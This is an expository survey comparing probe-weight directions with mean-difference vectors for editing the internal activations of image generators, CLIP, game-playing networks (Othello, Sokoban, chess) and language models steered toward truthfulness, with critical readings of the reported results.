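The case for the mean difference assumes that ε is uncorrelated with the concept. If it is not, the probe can be the better edit. In the two-activation example, change only the group means, from ±(1, 0) to ±(1, 0.8). Suppose the concept itself shifts only the first activation, by ±0.36, and the rest of the gap comes from an unrelated factor, such as lighting, that happens to differ between the groups and moves both activations. The mean difference now points along (1, 0.8), which is 39 degrees away from the concept. The probe points along

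Σ⁻¹(1, 0.8) ∝ (1, 0),

which is exactly right. Lighting also varies within each group, and the probe cancels it on that basis. The perfect result depends on the numbers chosen, but without balanced data the mean difference can lose its advantage.

Pahde et al. and Fel et al. could balance their data because they made the images themselves. Balancing is harder with hospital X-rays. Fel et al. also trained a classifier to detect collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest drain. In the 1,152 training X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. No one can X-ray the same patient at the same moment with and without a drain, so the team computed the drain direction from 600 X-rays with equal numbers of all four combinations of disease and drain. This removes the disease from the difference between X-rays with and without drains, but not other things that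 accompany drains, such as additional tubes or the use of a portable scanner.

The argument also assumes that the concept moves the activations in one fixed direction. A timestamp in a standard format may come close to doing this. Chest drains enter from either side and take different courses, so the average change they cause in the activations may describe few of them well. Fel and colleagues found that penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one. The first was the mean difference, and the others were the main directions in which individual differences departed from that mean.

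Some penalties using eight directions derived from features that a language model flagged as suspicious matched or exceeded the 56.0% worst-group accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. Ordinary training on the confounded X-rays reached 33.3%. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so each patient accounts for four percentage points of a group's accuracy. This sample is enough to show a large improvement over ordinary training, but too small to establish that the penalties beat training on balanced data.

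## Chosen units, attribute vectors and classifier boundaries in image generators

When an edit to an image generator has side effects, they are visible in the picture. For example, an edit meant to remove a smile can also make a woman look like a man. With an edited classifier, we would see only a different label. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers tried all three kinds of edit on image generators, mostly generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. It learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from real photographs.

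### Matching units to objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied GANs that produce churches, bedrooms, conference rooms and other scenes. They mostly edited an early layer with 512 channels, which they call units. To find out what a unit does, they enlarged its grid of activations to the size of the image and marked the places where it exceeded a threshold. They compared these places with the output of a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with the object it belongs to. The score for trees is

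IoU = (area both active and labelled "tree") / (area active, labelled "tree", or both).

One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many colours and shapes with a score of 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match. Of the 512 units in its layer, 31 matched tables or parts of tables. Scoring a unit on many images is safer than looking at a few. People called one unit a sofa unit after seeing the 20 images that activated it most strongly, but over 1,000 images it responded mostly to ceilings.

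A unit can match an object without helping to produce it, so the team also clamped sets of units either off, at zero, or on, at their average value where the object is present. The average causal effect is the amount of the object in the image with the units on, minus the amount with them off. An optimiser gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 to make this effect large, and the team kept the 20 units with the largest weights. The team designed the form of the edit by hand but used measurement and optimisation to choose where to apply it.

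### Removing trees, windows and distortions

In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a church generator. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 images. In the example images, the buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood. The generator had apparently computed parts of the building that the trees hid. The 53.3% figure covers only tree pixels, so the example images are the only evidence that the rest of the scene survives.

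Some objects are harder to remove. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or fewer. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest the generator has learned no alternative to chairs, since conference rooms nearly always have them. Redundancy may also contribute, as it did in the cheese maze. In a kitchen generator, large windows often appeared even when a unit specific to windows was inactive.

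The team also used units to repair bad images. They looked at the ten images that most activated each of the 512 units and, in about ten minutes total, flagged 20 units associated with visible distortions. They measured the repair with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the generated images are more realistic.

| Units switched off | Fréchet inception distance | Share of ratings preferring the edited image |
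|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flagged units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The comparison with random units makes this result convincing, because switching off 20 random units does not help. But the team tested the repair on images that strongly activated the flagged units, so the improvement in ordinary output would be smaller.

### Why a door needs a building

To insert a door, Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at a single position. On a building, this produced a door whose size, style and angle suited the wall. It worked especially well where there was already a window. The same activations produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

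The team traced the edit through the later layers to find where it was lost. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked near the end of the network, but it grew less near trees and sky than near buildings. The later layers evidently combine the door signal with information about its surroundings. This helps prevent absurd images, but it also means users cannot force a door into a place where the generator would not normally draw one.

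### Smile vectors and unbalanced photographs

Attribute vectors change the latent code instead of chosen units. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) converted photographs of faces into latent codes with an encoder network, then subtracted the mean code of faces without an attribute from the mean code of faces with it. Some of the vectors also changed other attributes. Making a face more male tended to add a moustache, because the two attributes often occurred together in the dataset.

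*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) reports a less obvious case, in which removing a smile with the smile vector also made faces look more male. In CelebA, a collection of labelled celebrity photographs, about 40% of the men smile, compared with 53% of the others. (White's text gives 42% and 58%, but in his table these are the shares of men and non-men in the dataset.) Men therefore make up 35% of the smiling group and 48% of the unsmiling group. If the effects are additive, as in the earlier politeness example, the smile vector contains −0.13 times the male vector, so subtracting it adds 0.13 times the male vector.

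White duplicated images until the groups were balanced for gender, and the male features no longer appeared in his examples. He used the same method to separate smiling from having an open mouth, where the imbalance is much larger. Mouths are open in 75% of the smiling photographs and 23% of the others, so the uncorrected smile vector contains about half an open-mouth vector. After balancing, he could adjust the two attributes separately.

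Balancing requires a label for the unwanted attribute. White's vector for removing blur, computed from CelebA's blur labels, also brightened the images. He concluded that the people who labelled the photographs had called dark ones blurry more often, but the dataset had no brightness label to correct for this. He therefore blurred a large set of images with a filter and took the difference between the average codes of the originals and the blurred copies. Each pair had the same face and lighting, and the new vector reduced blur without brightening the images. This approach works for any attribute that software can add to a photograph, though a smile is harder to add than blur.

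White proposed measuring the quality of an attribute vector by using it as a classifier. The blur vector from the labels reached 95% accuracy, but this test did not detect that its edits also clearly changed the brightness of the pictures.

### Crossing a classifier's boundary

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, edited faces along directions learned by probes. Their method, InterFaceGAN, used a separate network to score 500,000 generated faces for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they trained a linear SVM on 70% of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces to separate the two groups by latent code. The edit adds αn to a face's latent code, where n is the unit vector perpendicular to the SVM's flat boundary, or hyperplane, and α sets the size of the edit.

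The classifiers were at least 95.6% accurate on held-out faces with extreme scores. On the remaining faces, which include many ambiguous ones, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. All five edits worked in the examples, but the face stopped looking like the same person once the code was more than about 5 units from the boundary, a distance random codes almost never reach.

Making a face older also tended to make it male, and adding glasses changed both age and gender. The directions for these attributes overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.49 between age and gender, 0.38 between age and glasses, and 0.52 between gender and glasses. The pose and smile directions were nearly at right angles to all the others. Shen and colleagues attribute the overlap mainly to the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often.

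The difference between probe weights and mean differences mattered a lot in image classifiers but should be small here. The generator's random codes have uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, so the two methods give the same direction if an attribute depends linearly on the code. The SVM directions therefore have the same weakness as White's smile vector, and a better classifier would not remove it.

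To change age without changing gender, the team subtracted the part of the age direction that lies along the gender direction:

n_age − (n_age · n_gender) n_gender.

The age and gender directions have a cosine of 0.49, so a step of α = 3 along the original age direction also moves the code 1.47 units along the gender direction. Using the corrected direction eliminates the movement along the gender direction and reduces the movement along the original age direction from 3 units to 2.28. In the team's examples, faces aged without becoming male, and glasses appeared without changes in age or gender.

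The correction failed in the second of the two latent spaces of StyleGAN, a later generator that converts its random code into a second code before producing the image. The age and glasses directions in that space were nearly at right angles, so there was almost nothing to subtract, yet making a face older still added glasses. A cosine near zero between two directions therefore does not guarantee that editing one attribute leaves the other unchanged.

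Shen and colleagues also repaired distorted faces, using an SVM trained with 4,000 bad images they had labelled by hand. The example images improve, but there is no measurement like the one for the 20 flagged units, so it is unclear which approach repairs images better.

### A matched pair against one feature

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which turn noise into an image, usually guided by a text prompt. Researchers can easily make matched pairs for these models by changing a few words of the prompt and keeping the same noise. *SHIFT* (2026) builds steering vectors from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style".

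In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared edits from a matched pair of prompts with edits from a single sparse autoencoder feature on 1,000 tasks, such as turning a green dress red. For the matched pair, they generated images from the original and target prompts with the same noise and took the difference between the average activations in the object's region. To choose a feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated each feature most and averaged their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a model that places images and text in a common space. They then picked the feature whose average embedding was closest to the difference between the embeddings of, for example, "red dress" and "dress". Both edits added a vector of the same length to the object's region, at ten possible strengths.

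The table shows results for two fast generators and for SANA, the slower teacher model for SANA-Sprint. Each cell gives the increase in similarity to the target text, followed by the visible change outside the object, both multiplied by 1,000. The features come from one of the 15 autoencoders the team tested on each generator.

| Generator | New prompt | Matched pair | One feature |
|---|---|---|---|
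| SANA-Sprint | 37.9 / 393 | 38.8 / 147 | 33.4 / 166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 36.4 / 290 | 29.0 / 60 | 21.7 / 52 |
| SANA | 39.3 / 421 | 34.8 / 219 | 30.0 / 242 |

The matched pair had the stronger effect on all three generators, and on the two SANA models it also changed less of the surroundings. With the best autoencoder for each generator, a single feature produced 86%, 78% and 86% of the matched pair's gain. The averages over all 15 were 79%, 69% and 82%. This is a good result for the features, because the matched pair had the easier task of editing the same scene its vector came from, and it required the target image to exist already. The comparison does not test whether a vector from one dress would turn another dress red.

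The absolute gains are less reliable. For every task, Xu and colleagues reported the strength with the highest SigLIP 2 score, and they had also used SigLIP 2 to choose the features. As with COAST, picking the best of several strengths inflates the gains, and the comparison includes no random direction to show by how much. Reporting only the best-scoring strength also hides the side effects of a strong edit. In one example, doubling the strength of a "red dress" feature did not increase the effect on the dress but nearly doubled the change elsewhere.

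The SANA tests used features from autoencoders trained on SANA-Sprint, so the features transferred from the fast model to its teacher. The change outside the object was much larger in the teacher, but this was also true for the matched-pair vector, which the team computed separately for each model. The increase therefore probably comes from the teacher itself rather than from the transfer. Colours and textures were easier to change than shapes or states, such as whether an umbrella is open.

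A separate test of removing artistic styles had a better control, which used the feature for a different style. The team picked one feature for each of ten styles and reversed its contribution wherever it was strongly active. With the best settings, this suppressed the style in 53.8% of cases on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on Nitro, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% for the control.

Selecting individual activations worked less well in audio generators. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) adapted a method that keeps only the activations that best distinguish two groups. It found no steering effect until it added the selected values as a vector, as is done with a mean difference.

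### Choosing features in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, edited the image half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They clamped one autoencoder feature at a time to a high value and recorded which of 5,000 words CLIP then matched to the images. A quarter of the features in one layer gave control over about 550 words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the layer's ordinary activations. The features reached more words in total because the autoencoder has 49,152 of them, while the layer has only 768 activations. Per item tested, the ordinary activations reached more words, so a randomly chosen feature is not more likely to be useful.

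The team also used mean differences to choose which features to remove, setting to zero any feature whose average activation was sufficiently higher in images with an unwanted attribute than in images without it. When CLIP classified celebrities by gender, removing features for blond hair raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1% in the layers chosen as the best of twelve. The reported percentages fit a group of 180 people, so this is a gain of six correct answers. On Waterbirds, removing background features raised worst-group accuracy only from 22.4% to 24.6%. Allowing accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4% raised the best results to 86.7% for celebrities and 36.6% for Waterbirds.

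Joseph and colleagues had matched pairs for a third problem, in which a written word misleads CLIP about what an image shows. They compared ordinary images with copies to which they had added text, and removed 495 features. Accuracy on three sets of misleading images rose from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. The results may differ between tasks partly because of how the team chose the features. Birds and backgrounds are correlated in Waterbirds, so comparing backgrounds can also select features that CLIP needs to recognise the bird. The text pairs avoid this problem.

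## Game-playing networks whose internal board or plan is edited with probes

Probe directions have had their best results in networks that play board games. A computer can replay a game and record exactly what is on every square, so researchers can train a probe for each square on perfect labels. They can also check an edit strictly, because the rules determine which moves are legal on the edited board.

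### Changing one square in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation does not explain this, because a second copy trained without any games that used one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

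To test whether the network keeps track of the board, the team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, while non-linear probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. To turn a white disc black, the team used the gradient of the non-linear probe's loss to change the activations until the probe's output was "black". They edited only the activations at the latest move and repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards. The repetition matters because attention keeps bringing in information from the unedited activations at earlier moves. In one example, the disc was back to its original colour one layer after the first edit.

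Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The network represents

r = sc,

which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move. Recovering the colour takes another multiplication, c = sr, and a linear probe can only add. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for linear probes on colours. Nanda and colleagues could then replace the repeated gradient steps with a single step at each layer along the probe direction for the desired state of the square.

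Both teams scored the edits by the moves the network predicted afterwards. If the edited board has N legal moves, the score is the number of illegal moves among the network's N most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so every mistake counts twice.

| Study and edit | No edit | Non-linear probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
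| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 | – |
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 | – |
| Nanda and colleagues, change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues, second half of the game | 1.99 | – | 0.11 |

A score of 0.10 means one wrong move in about twenty edits, which is very precise. The baseline makes no edit rather than adding a random vector, but a random disturbance is unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of one particular new board.

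Probes have an advantage over matched pairs on the unreachable boards. The input is a list of moves, and changing one move usually changes several discs, so it is hard to find two lists whose boards differ in only one square. For an unreachable board, no list of moves produces the position. A probe can be trained on ordinary games, and its direction still works on combinations of discs that never occur in them.

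Near the end of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, so the network may have a shortcut that does not need the full board. Edits to the internal board still change its moves. In a related but less precise edit, Nanda and colleagues trained probes to detect which discs had just changed colour, then subtracted the probe's direction to undo one change. This lowered the error from 1.69 to 0.49.

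*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar results from the same procedure in a smaller version of the network, with four layers and one attention head per layer, using newly trained probes.

### Rerouting a Sokoban agent

An agent's plan is harder to label than a board, because it concerns moves the agent has not made yet. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) obtained labels by letting the agent finish each level and then looking back at its moves, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three convolutional layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels with the same 8 × 8 layout as the board.

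For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both can also predict "never". Each probe uses only the 32 activations at that square, so each possible prediction has a vector of 32 weights that applies anywhere on the board. The experimenter chooses the location separately from the vector, whereas the cheese vector in the earlier maze was tied to one location.

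The team built levels with a short and a long route, 200 for the agent's path and 200 for the path of a box. The agent normally takes the short route. To redirect it, they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step and a direction vector to the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Route and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
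|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the probe vectors, and they succeeded more often than one might expect. For the agent's path at layer 3, the five random vectors had an average success rate of 28% with a standard deviation of 38 points, which is possible only if at least one of them succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Any strong enough disturbance on the short route may make the agent leave it, and the levels offer only one other route. The box result at layer 3 is therefore more convincing evidence that the vector's direction matters, although the success rate is lower.

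When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits, success fell much more for edits to the agent's path than for edits to the box's. So the agent edit seems to work largely by closing off squares, much like the clamped regions in Heist.

They also tried the vectors on 200 levels that the agent always fails unless it gets extra time before its first move. In these levels, the agent pushes a box into the entrance of a corridor that it still needs to enter. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box aside, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. An edit that only disrupted the agent's plan would be unlikely to do this. The results depended on the layer. At layer 2, the agent vector was highly successful, but the box vector was no better than a random one.

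### Choosing the Sokoban channels by hand

Ordinary Sokoban levels are less favourable to probes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another network of the same design and tested edits on hard levels. They report that simply adding the probe vector, as Bush and colleagues did, is not enough there. Their edit makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen value α,

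a′ = a + max(0, α − w · a) w / ‖w‖²,

and also sets the scores for the other directions to zero. The box probe changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, leaving out pushes that would obviously trap the box. For the agent probe, the two rates were 7.1% and 20.7%.

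A probe's predictive performance was a poor guide to how well it worked for control. A probe that predicted which box the agent would push next had an F1 score of 74.2%, slightly above the agent probe's 72.3%, but its success rate was only 15.1% even in the best case.

A year later, part of the same team looked through all 96 channels of this network and found that many can be read without a probe (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. The team labelled 20 channels for box movements and 10 for agent movements, then edited the activations by hand to make the agent take a different action. They tested this on 10,000 moves.

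| Activations edited | Intended change of action |
|---|---|
| Box probe direction | 82.5% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent probe direction | 20.7% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Channels for the next action only | 98.9–99.7% |

Hand-designed edits did about as well as the probe for boxes, with overlapping margins of error, and much better for the agent's own movements. The near-perfect scores in the last row are less impressive because they come from editing channels that pass the chosen move to the output, which is closer to overriding a decision than to changing a plan.

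The comparison is not quite even, because the two probe scores are identical to the best-case figures from 2024, which came from hard levels, while the 2025 study used medium levels unless it states otherwise. The hand edits also can't be said to beat the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved, because that figure comes from a different network and covers a whole route instead of one action.

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to weights on channels that only correlate with the plan, the same weakness that made classifier weights miss the causal direction in image networks. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing those weights from the probe and repeating the edit. They did test the channel labels by erasing what groups of channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 channels with path information lowered the share of levels solved by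 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The number of channels does not explain the gap, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

Labeling the channels took far more work than training a probe, and 21 channels remained unexplained. The team used an automatic method to find similar channels in four more networks, but it reports the edits for only one network.

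### Pieces and playing strength in a chess model

Chess experiments compare probe directions and mean differences more directly. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained 8-layer and 16-layer transformers on 16 million human games written as text. Linear probes for the larger model identified the contents of 99.6% of squares.

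For the first test, Karvonen chose a piece that the model was about to move, subtracted the probe direction for that piece on that square, and sampled five new moves. Only 40.5% of the unedited model's moves would have been legal with the piece gone. The edit raised this to 92.0% over 5,000 positions. In one example, the edit also made the probes' readings for nearby pawns less distinct, which the legal-move rate does not measure. Choosing the best strength for each position raised the rate to about 98%, so much of the remaining error comes from using the same α for every position. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) likewise found that the edit should shrink exponentially as the list of moves grows.

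Using sparse autoencoder features made probe-based edits less effective in this task. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, edited the internal board of a 12-layer chess model and measured how much probability the model gave to moves that were legal on the new board. This probability reached 88% with linear probes trained directly on the activations and 41% with probes based on autoencoder features.

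Karvonen's second test concerned the players' skill, which the model can infer only from their moves. The skill vector is the difference in mean activations between 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players. The games are not matched pairs, because strong and weak players also reach different positions. The table shows win rates against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, with draws counted as half a win.

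| Model and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The large gains come only when the game opens with random moves. Karvonen suggests that such an opening resembles weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. A skill probe supports this, as it classified 99.4% of the random openings as low-skill. The vector probably restores ability that the random opening suppressed, so the gain is small on the standard board, where there is little to restore.

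The alternative vector was the skill probe's direction for strong players minus its direction for weak ones. After random openings, it raised the larger model's win rate to 42.2%, compared with 43.2% for the mean-difference vector. It raised the smaller model's win rate to 24.7%, compared with 31.3%. If each win rate comes from 5,000 games, the gap for the larger model could be chance, but the gap for the smaller model is too large to be.

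Karvonen writes that the mean difference did better than the probe in every skill test, but the published figures for subtracting skill do not fit that claim. The probe lowered the win rates to 7.9% and 3.8% in games labeled as starting from the standard board, where the mean difference lowered them only to 11.9% and 5.5%. The claim would hold if the probe results actually came from random openings, so one of the labels may be wrong.

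### Why the probe edits work

Exact labels are the most obvious explanation. They improve the evaluation because, as Davis and colleagues point out, one can check that an edit is correct and not merely plausible. They may also improve the edits, but this is untested, because none of these studies added errors to the labels and measured the result. Changing the labels from colours to "mine" and "yours" greatly affected how well a linear probe could read the board, but Nanda and colleagues do not report steering with the linear colour probes.

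Edits may also work well in Othello-GPT because it learned from random moves, so no strategy links the contents of one square to those of another. Karvonen notes that earlier edits worked poorly in an Othello model trained on human games, which seems to support this explanation. But that model was trained on only about 130,000 games, and Karvonen's chess model, trained on 16 million human games, was easy to edit. The amount of data may therefore matter more than the strategy in it. Li and colleagues also tried penalizing changes to the other 63 squares. This did not clearly help, which suggests that spillover between squares caused few of the errors.

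Confounding becomes a problem with more abstract concepts. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines how a chess transformer represents pins, in which a piece cannot move because it would expose its king. A linear probe detected pins well, and an edit along the mean-difference direction changed the network's evaluation of positions. But an equally large edit for a broader concept had a greater effect, although the two directions were almost at right angles. The broader concept was a king in line with an enemy piece that could attack along that line. The recommended move rarely changed.

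The best-tested explanation is the use of several small edits. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's predictions changed only if they edited enough layers. In Sokoban, editing more squares of the long route helped when α was small and did harm when it was large. Chess is a partial exception. In Karvonen's smaller model, editing the best single layer gave 85.5% legal moves, close to the 90.4% from editing four layers. But editing the worst layer gave only 7.7%, so the main benefit of editing several layers is not having to find the right one.

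These results do not show that a probe direction is better than a mean difference for editing a single square, because neither Othello study nor Bush and colleagues compared the two. The comparison would be easy. A researcher could take the mean difference in activations between positions where the square holds the player's own disc and positions where it holds the opponent's, edit with each direction, and count the illegal moves that follow.

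## Probe weights against mean differences for truthfulness in language models

No set of rules determines whether an answer is true in the way that the rules of Othello determine whether a move is legal, so researchers who steer language models towards the truth rely on collections of true and false answers. Both a probe direction and a mean difference can be computed from the same collection, and two studies from 2023 compared them as edits. The mean difference did better in both, but neither study made the two edits equally disruptive. Later work has made that comparison on newer models and tested how widely a "truth direction" applies.

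### Probes choose the heads, a mean difference sets the shift

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, edited LLaMA-7B with the help of TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions each come with several true and several false answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Join each question to each of its answers, run the model, and record the output of every attention head at the last token. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all.
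2. Train a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and measure its accuracy on held-out examples.
3. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes, typically 48 of them.
4. Shift the output of those heads each time the model generates a token.

The shift at each head is

a′ = a + ασθ,

where θ is a direction of length 1 and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. Some heads vary much more than others, and σ lets one α suit them all. With α = 15, every chosen head moves fifteen standard deviations, far outside its normal range, while the other 95% of heads receive no direct edit.

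The best probe classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly, but the team preferred the mean difference to the probe weights for θ. The method therefore combines probing with mean differences.

To compare directions, the team kept the heads fixed and tuned α separately for each direction. One alternative direction came from contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that separates statements with opposite truth values without using truth labels. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether the answers were truthful and informative. The last column shows how much the edit changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text, measured as KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes.

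| Direction | α | Truthful | Truthful × informative | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 31.6% | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 32.3% | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 34.7% | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 36.3% | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 45.1% | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Steering with the mean difference raised the combined score by 11.8 points, while steering with the probe weights raised it by 4.3. Each direction used its best α, so a stronger probe edit would not have closed the gap. But the mean difference also disturbed ordinary text 4.5 times as much as the probe weights did. The results show that the mean difference can be used in a stronger edit, but not whether it improves the score more at the same strength.

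As α grows, truthfulness rises and informativeness falls, so their product rises to a peak and then drops. On Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, the method increased truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the product of the two scores rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. The share of informative answers therefore fell from about 93% to 84%.

The vectors also helped a little on other datasets. The model's accuracy in choosing true answers over false ones rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These tests offer fixed answers, so they cannot detect a loss of informativeness. Researchers still use the method as a baseline. For example, *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) applies it to Qwen3.5-9B with the same α of 15 and the same proportion of heads, 6 out of 128.

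### Matched statements and mass-mean probes

The answers in TruthfulQA differ in wording and length as well as truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built cleaner datasets from simple templates. For each city, they wrote one true and one false statement of the form "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that an ending such as "China" gave no clue to whether a statement was true. Other sets contained number comparisons, translations of Spanish words, and negated versions of the city and translation statements.

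To find where LLaMA-2 stores a statement's truth, Marks and Tegmark gave it a prompt asking it to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They copied activations from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". One influential group of activations was at the end of the statement and its full stop. They trained their probes on an activation from this group and later edited the whole group.

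Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe starts from the mean difference θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. They classify statements like those in training with the filter Σ⁻¹θ and steer by adding the pattern θ, which is consistent with the earlier analysis of image classifiers. On datasets of a different kind, where the covariance Σ might not apply, they also classify with θ.

Mass-mean probes transferred to other datasets about as accurately as logistic regression in the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, but less accurately in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the two larger models, probes trained by either method only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish-translation statements.

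The methods differed much more in the causal test. Marks and Tegmark showed the model two labelled translations followed by an unlabelled one, then added the truth direction to false statements or subtracted it from true ones. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements, the effect is

(D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

which is 0 if the edit does nothing and 1 if the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. In each cell of the table, the first number is for logistic regression and the second for the mean difference.

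| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
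| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

In the first four rows, the mean difference wins 14 of 16 comparisons, but the large gaps are all in the smaller model.

Some of the gap may come from the size of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own score, one step turned the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe with weights w, that step is

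(w · θ / ‖w‖²) w,

which is the projection of the mean difference onto w. It is shorter than θ unless the two directions coincide. At an angle of 75 degrees, the probe edit would be only a quarter as long as the mean-difference edit.

The vectors in the last row come from non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token, and they classify truth poorly when used as probes. Yet the mean difference from this text had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model, close to the 0.77 from city statements. Truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the translations used for the test, so making a statement seem more plausible could have the same effect as making it seem true. Repeating the test on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would distinguish between these two explanations.

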